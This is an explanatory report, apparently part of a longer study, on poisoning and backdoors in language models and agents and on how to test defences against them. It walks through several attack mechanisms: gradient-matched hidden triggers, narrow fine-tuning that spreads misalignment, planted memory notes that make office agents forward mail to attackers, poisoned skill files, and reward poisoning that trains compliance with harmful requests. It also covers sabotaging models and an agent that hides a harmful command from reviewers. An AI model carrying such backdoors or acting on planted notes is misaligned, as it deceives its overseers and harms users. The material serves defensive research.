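Auditors can measure recall by testing themselves on models that someone else has deliberately altered. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had a person and an automated auditing agent examine models at Anthropic. They identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But none of the three had been trained to hide the sabotage. If the same audit finds nothing in another model, that is evidence against open sabotage but much weaker evidence against a backdoor. Automated audits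 of the Phantom Transfer models, for example, often missed the planted preference, especially when it had a trigger. Cryptographic backdoors can make it infeasible for any auditor to find the behaviour from a model's answers alone.

The washing-machine company could run its own blind test. One employee would fine-tune ten copies of the assistant to recommend invented repair shops under different conditions, mix them with ten clean copies, and give all twenty to the auditor. If the auditor found nine of the ten poisoned copies, the company would have a rough estimate of her recall for that kind of attack, but no estimate for triggers the employee hadn't thought of.

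## Preparing for attacks that existing defences were not built for

No blind test can include every future attack, because nobody can predict them all. But most new attacks began when a researcher noticed an assumption that defenders were making and found a case where it was false. Four recent kinds of attack are worth studying because they began this way. In each, defenders can still observe something useful, but they usually have to look somewhere new.

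### Planted behaviour that never occurs in the data

Defenders often assume that the training data contains some trace of the attack that they can search for, such as the trigger or the bad answer. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. They did this so that a dataset's owner could prove that someone had trained a model on it.

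They used gradient matching, which *Witches' Brew* had used on pictures. The secret prompt was 256 random tokens, and the response was between one and ten. They searched for other texts that would push the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret pair:

> Find the text that makes cos(∇L(secret pair), ∇L(text)) as large as possible.

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the secret pair would change two parameters by +3 and −4, and a text would change them by +1 and −3, the cosine is 0.95. The search adjusted the probability of each token at each position before drawing any actual tokens.

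The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and less than 0.005% of their training tokens were poisoned. The largest model trained on 10 billion tokens, so fewer than 500,000 were poisoned, about as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Bouaziz and colleagues counted a response token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of that, or 0.04%, and the probability of the largest model's result arising by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something, but it doesn't show that the model can reliably produce the whole response. Putting the secret pair directly into the data worked better than this indirect method.

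Searching the data for the trigger or the answer is useless against this attack. But the poison was easy to spot because it was a jumble of unrelated words, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also work, although the average perplexity they report, 8.6, would be normal for fluent prose and may be a logarithm. Existing filters therefore stop the attack in its present form, but defenders should watch for a version that produces readable text. The attacker also has to know the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and train their own model. If defenders see the secret prompt in use, gradient-based attribution might suit this attack unusually well because the poison is built to have the same gradient as the bad answer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

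### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad example can also make it behave badly in unrelated ways. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A reviewer who found insecure code in a training set would probably expect it to teach the model only to write insecure code, and so would miss these other effects.

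In a second paper from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on data that this time had no visibly bad content. The data combined about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. The trained model behaved normally until a user asked for that format, and then it often adopted Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. No example mentioned Hitler or contained anything harmful, so the model had inferred the persona from facts that are harmless individually. A judge that read many examples together might do better than one that read them one at a time. A random sample of 1,000 examples from that dataset would contain about 29 of the 90.

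Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, investigated whether ordinary data dilutes such effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make money quickly, but it gave one 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Although nobody had designed a trigger, the model had learned to associate the bad behaviour with fish and extended it to other topics related to the sea.

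When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat, its rate of misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they asked for the answers in the form of program code, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and still 22.3% with only 20%. A little ordinary chat was therefore enough to hide the problem from the standard questions, and adding much more barely reduced it. Training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples afterwards worked much better, lowering the rate in the code format to 0.41%, although this was ten times the rate without the format.

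Defenders can look for this by asking their standard safety questions in the style of each source they trained on. The washing-machine company, for example, could write the same questions as forum posts and as staff tickets. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs 0.41% of the time, it would need about 730 answers in the right format.

How far a backdoor spreads beyond its intended trigger seems to vary a great deal. *Lilith* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on one trigger and then activates the backdoor with a family of others that the model has never seen. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a backdoor whose trigger was a citation of a technical standard. The initial hypothesis was that any citation with a section number would activate it, but tests with 42 different phrases supported a narrower rule. A defender who has blocked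 one trigger therefore can't tell whether she has closed the backdoor without testing variations on that trigger.

### Memory that outsiders can write to

Data controls usually end when training does, on the assumption that a deployed model no longer learns. But many agents now keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or a colleague's new address, and look them up later. An attacker who gets a false note into that memory can change what the agent does, much as a poisoned retrieval store can. This attack has the same delay before the harm as data poisoning, though it falls outside the narrow definition.

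Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked office assistants using only emails. In their example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, the assistant saves this as a fact, and weeks later it sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, about 98% of the planted messages got into memory and about 60% later changed what the agent did. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

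The obvious defence is to check every note before saving it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemPoison* with 1,227 attacks of three kinds on ten language models. Some attacks put the whole false claim in one note. Others split it across several, so that one note might say that the company has two systems for ordering parts, another that the newer one is faster, and a third that the newer one is at a certain address, which is the attacker's. The rest used a dormant note, such as an instruction about who gets a copy of the month-end report, that matters only in a certain situation.

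Without a defence, the agents gave the attacker's answer in 62.6% of cases. GPT-5 was slightly worse than average, at 66.9%, so a stronger model didn't help. Checking each new note for consistency cut the success rate of single false notes from 45.4% to 4.8%. The check was much less effective against split claims, which still succeeded 22.5% of the time, and dormant notes, at 27.8%, because neither looks harmful when it arrives.

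The defender has one large advantage over someone with a poisoned training set, because she can delete a note and ask again. Gao and colleagues measure the influence of note i as Δᵢ, the difference between the agent's answers with and without it. For two notes, they also calculate

> interaction = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − (difference when both notes are missing).

Suppose the attack needs both notes, and a change from the attacker's answer to the right one scores 1. Removing either note alone scores 1, and removing both also scores 1. The interaction is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which shows that the notes work together. When Gao and colleagues removed the notes they knew to be planted, between 89% and 96% of the bad answers became correct. A real defender would have to find those notes first, but testing a few dozen retrieved notes takes minutes and requires no retraining.

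Newer attacks leave even less to inspect. Many agents load "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a demonstration that one malicious entry in a shared collection can reach every agent that installs such files automatically. Checking hashes doesn't help, because the file is exactly what its author published. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that a poisoned text can cause malicious code to run on the user's computer if the agent has system tools. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent writes the harmful skill itself. The attacker influences the agent's experiences, and the agent's normal procedure for learning from successful tasks turns them into harmful guidance. Nobody has tampered with a file, so the defender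 would have to keep a record of which experiences each skill came from.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer to a maths problem or runs its code. An attacker can poison this training without tampering with the checker or falsifying any answers. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoned only the tasks. Each poisoned task combined a harmful request with a maths, science or programming problem, in a framing that made a refusal end the answer before the problem was solved. Refusals earned no reward, while answers that complied and then solved the problem correctly earned the full reward, so training strengthened compliance whenever the framing was present.

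After training on 200 such tasks among 8,000 to 13,000 normal ones, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to between 61% and 76% of requests that used the framing. Models trained only on clean tasks did so for 11% to 26%, so the framing is a mild jailbreak even without poisoning. The paper's summary gives an average increase of 73%, but its main results imply about 54 percentage points. On requests without the framing, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones, and they were just as good at the tasks.

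A developer who watched only the reward would see a normal training run. However, the poisoned tasks contain harmful requests in plain words, which don't belong in a set of maths problems, so somebody who read the tasks could find them. Unlike other training, reinforcement learning also produces a record of everything the model tried. A program that scanned those attempts for harmful text would detect the behaviour while it was still developing.

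Attackers can also exploit the feedback that people and reward models give during training. In a 2024 attack that Guo and colleagues describe, poisoned preference data made a model's answers much longer when the trigger was present. A safety filter wouldn't catch this, because long answers aren't harmful. An accidental loophole in a training environment can also do damage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which models that learned to exploit faulty scoring became misaligned more broadly. An attacker could in principle publish a useful training environment with such a loophole and wait for developers to adopt it.

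### Weaknesses that defences add

A defence is itself software, often another language model, and it can fail in its own ways. Inoculation prompting is an example. Developers who have to train a model on some bad behaviour add an instruction to the training examples permitting that behaviour, such as a statement that cheating is allowed on these tasks. The model is supposed to learn to misbehave only when told to, and the developers leave the instruction out after training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

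The method works on standard tests, but it amounts to planting a trigger on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues used it when training models on the examples based on Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without the added instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Some called themselves Hitler even when the instruction told them never to adopt an unexpected character. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes an alternative meant to leave fewer of these "surprising backdoors".

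In a different experiment, Dubiński and colleagues weakened the effect by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers rather than another model's. Misaligned answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and they saw none under a harmless or opposite instruction. But the same change didn't help a Qwen model, so a developer can't count on it.

A more basic problem with judges and rewriting models is that they read the attacker's text. He can include arguments or instructions meant to sway the judge. If the judge is public, he can also run it and submit only the examples it accepts, as Phantom Transfer did. A judge with a backdoor could approve everything that contains a certain phrase and still pass every test the developer gives it.

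Faults can also pass from one model to the next. Developers increasingly use current models to write, rewrite or judge the training data for later ones, and in the subliminal-learning experiments a preference passed between models through text that never mentioned it. A developer who discovers that a model was poisoned therefore has to find everything it wrote or approved. Using two judge models from different developers helps against a fault in one of them, but not if both learned from the same poisoned web pages.

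A badly chosen filter may do more harm than the attack. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a standard perplexity filter lowered the success rate of memory attacks only from 62.6% to 58.6%, while the agents' accuracy on clean tasks fell from 94.4% to 61.3%.

### Testing a defence against people who know it

A developer can't test a defence on attacks that don't exist yet, but she can find out how it copes with attacks that its designer didn't have in mind. A reasonable procedure has these steps:

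1. Fix everything about the defence in advance, including thresholds and what counts as a detection.
2. Give the defence to people who didn't build it, and let them design attacks against it.
3. Include whole families of attack that nobody used while designing the defence, not just new trigger words.
4. Try each attack with several amounts of poison, and repeat each run with different random seeds.
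5. Run the same defence on clean data and clean models, and measure what it wrongly removes or flags.
6. Report the worst result for each family as well as the average.

The washing-machine company could test its forum filter this way on a small scale. Three employees who didn't write the filter would each design a kind of attack. Testing each attack with 15, 60 and 240 poisoned answers, using three seeds for each amount, takes 27 training runs, plus three on clean data. The employees should also try variations on their own triggers afterwards. These could follow the test prompts in *Inoculation Adapters*, which include the original instruction, rewordings, the opposite instruction, and sentences that share only a keyword or a subject with it.

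The harm a defence does on clean data deserves more careful measurement than it usually gets. A memory filter that rejects every change of address would stop the attack on the office assistant, and it would look harmless in a test where no address really changes. A fair test has to include honest notes that resemble the attacks.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) comes close to this procedure. It set a rule for recovering triggers from a fine-tuned model's parameters, then applied it unchanged to kinds of trigger invented afterwards and to two model designs that had not been used to develop it. With ordinary backdoors, the rule ranked the real trigger first in all 14 runs. With four variants designed to evade it, the rule missed the same two models every time on one model design.

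The paper rightly treats those four variants as one result with a 25% miss rate, which implies two misses among eight models. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3% to 65%. Counting all four variants separately would give eight misses in 32 and an interval of about 11% to 43%, which would make the result look far more certain without any new information. Even the eight models aren't fully independent, because both misses involved the same trigger design.

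### How current benchmarks measure up

By these standards, the memory benchmark by Gao and colleagues does well on controls and on measuring a defence's side effects. It runs every case with and without the attacker's note, repeats each run five times, and reports accuracy on clean tasks. But its attacks are a fixed set, so they can't adapt to a defence, and it doesn't vary the number of planted notes. Its clean runs leave out the attacker's note without replacing it with an honest one of the same kind, so they may understate how much a strict filter would reduce accuracy in practice.

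EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, tests how far the effects of narrow training spread, not how well a defence works. It uses 3,202 questions, where most earlier studies used a handful, and scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Twelve of its 13 training sets have a control that pairs the same requests with good answers. Models trained on the controls showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment in the other models, and not the fine-tuning or the test questions. The separate scores are useful because models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

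EMERGE has two weaknesses for a defender. It trained each model only once on each dataset, and in other experiments changing only the random seed could turn a backdoor that hardly worked into one that nearly always did. It also drops any test question on the same subject as the training data, because it is meant to measure only what spreads to other subjects. For a model trained on a mixture, those questions may be the ones that bring out the bad behaviour, as the maritime questions did, so someone looking for poison should put them back.

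Most backdoor evaluations also test a detector with the exact trigger from training, which *Lilith* criticizes as a blind spot. Competitions, in which organizers plant backdoors and entrants try to find them, avoid some of these problems. The entrants don't know the triggers, and the organizers can include clean models to expose false alarms. But the organizers normally choose their backdoors before seeing anyone's method. A second round, in which attackers study the winning entries and try to beat them, would give much better evidence about how long a defence is likely to last.

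### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately, give it time to write a fix, and then publish what they found. AI flaw disclosure is an attempt to do the same for AI systems, but it doesn't work well for poisoning. Hundreds of developers whom the publisher doesn't know may have copied a poisoned dataset. No one can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and often the only fix is to train it again.

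Disclosure works best when one party can act on everyone's behalf, as the publishers of several image datasets did when they added hashes. A useful report on a poisoned dataset would give the hash of the affected version, the planted behaviour, the number of poisoned examples, and any models known to have been trained on it. Developers who recorded the hashes of their training data could then check whether they had used that version.

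Catalogues of attacks, by contrast, help developers think of threats before anyone has found a flaw in their system. The best known is MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and real cases. OWASP's entry on poisoning refers readers to the ATLAS case on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A catalogue can only contain what somebody has already seen and reported. A developer who works through it will be ready for attacks like the one on Tay, but not necessarily for an attack through a skill file that her agent wrote itself.

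Publishing also helps attackers. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how to plant backdoors by editing a model's parameters directly. It argues that documenting a threat is strictly better than leaving it undocumented, citing an 1883 principle that a system shouldn't depend on its design staying secret. "Strictly" is too strong when no fix exists and the models are already in use. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing the mechanism, the measurements and a detection method, while sharing working triggers and poisoned files only with people who need them for testing.

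### Why miss rates don't multiply

No single defence covers all these attacks, so most proposals combine several. A typical design controls data sources, filters the data, limits how much a few examples can affect training, audits the finished model, and monitors it in use. For agents with memory, Torres and colleagues combine a policy on what to save with a screen that rechecks each note when the agent retrieves it, and report that this greatly reduces attacks with few drawbacks. Li and colleagues note that in systems that handle both pictures and text, defenders can no longer assume they know which input carries the attack, and recommend also monitoring the model's internal stages.

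People often multiply the miss rates of several defence layers to get a combined miss rate, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. If they do, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1%, or one attack in 1,000.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are crude and 100 are careful, and each of three layers of defence misses 10 of the crude ones and 90 of the careful ones. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but an attacker who has learned to be careful gets past all three with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. About 73 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, instead of the one that would succeed if the layers' misses were independent.

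In the memory experiments, Gao and colleagues measured how well three defences worked separately and together: giving less weight to unreliable sources, checking new notes for consistency, and filtering out notes that look unusual. The fifth column below shows our calculation of how well the combination would have worked if each defence had stopped the same fraction of attacks regardless of the others.

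| Attack | No defence | Each defence alone | All three, measured | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false note | 45.4% | 43.7%, 4.8%, 41.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Claim split over several notes | 51.7% | 17.0%, 22.5%, 20.4% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Dormant note | 76.7% | 71.8%, 27.8%, 54.1% | 14.2% | 18.3% |

Each defence looks strong against split claims, and multiplying their individual results predicts that 2.9% of attacks will succeed, but four times as many did. The three defences probably stop many of the same attacks, perhaps because a split claim fails as soon as any one of its notes is missing. The prediction is about right for a single false note, since only the consistency check has much effect. The combination did better than predicted against dormant notes, so multiplying can overestimate the number of successful attacks as well as underestimate it. The results are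 also averages over ten models and several kinds of memory, so multiplying them wouldn't be exact even if the defences were independent in each. The only reliable way to find out how well a combination works is to test it.

Layers of defence are more likely to fail together if they share a component. A filter, a rewriter and an auditor that all use the same language model have the same blind spots, and a backdoor in that model could disable all three.

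### Limits on what a deployed model can do

Some measures work even when the trigger is unknown, because they limit the damage rather than detect the poison. OWASP's poisoning entry recommends strict sandboxing, but mainly to keep unverified data away from the model. A separate entry on OWASP's list, Excessive Agency, covers models that can do too much. A developer who expects to miss some poison needs to restrict both the data that reaches the model and what the model can do.

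Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. The washing-machine assistant needs to read an order's status, but it doesn't need to issue refunds or see other customers' addresses. If it lacks the access to do those things, a trigger can't make it do them.

Isolation means running the system where its actions can't reach anything valuable. For example, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted depends on a download from the attacker's server, which fails if the agent's computer can connect only to a short list of approved addresses. The blocked connection is also a warning that something is wrong, perhaps the company's first. An attacker might get around this by hosting the download on a popular code-sharing site that the list has to include, so the company should also restrict running downloaded programs.

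Developers can also use isolation to separate reading from acting. The office assistant was vulnerable because the same agent read strangers' emails, wrote to memory and sent messages. A company could instead have one agent summarise incoming mail and give another permission to send messages. The second agent would treat the summaries as information rather than instructions. Changes to stored addresses would need a person's approval or a match in the company directory.

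Human confirmation works for actions that are rare and high-stakes. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands a day, and five of them install software, spend money or send data outside the company. An employee can review five requests carefully, but if the agent asks about all 500, she will soon approve them without reading. She also has to see the actual command rather than the agent's description, because a poisoned agent can leave out the harmful part, as one did in the experiments with stolen credentials.

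These limits don't prevent harm done through words alone, because an assistant needs no special permission to give a slanted summary, make a false medical claim or recommend the wrong repair shop. The washing-machine company can still check each recommended repair shop against its list of approved businesses before the customer sees the answer. But that works only because somebody made the list in advance, and nobody can write such a list for everything a general assistant might be asked.
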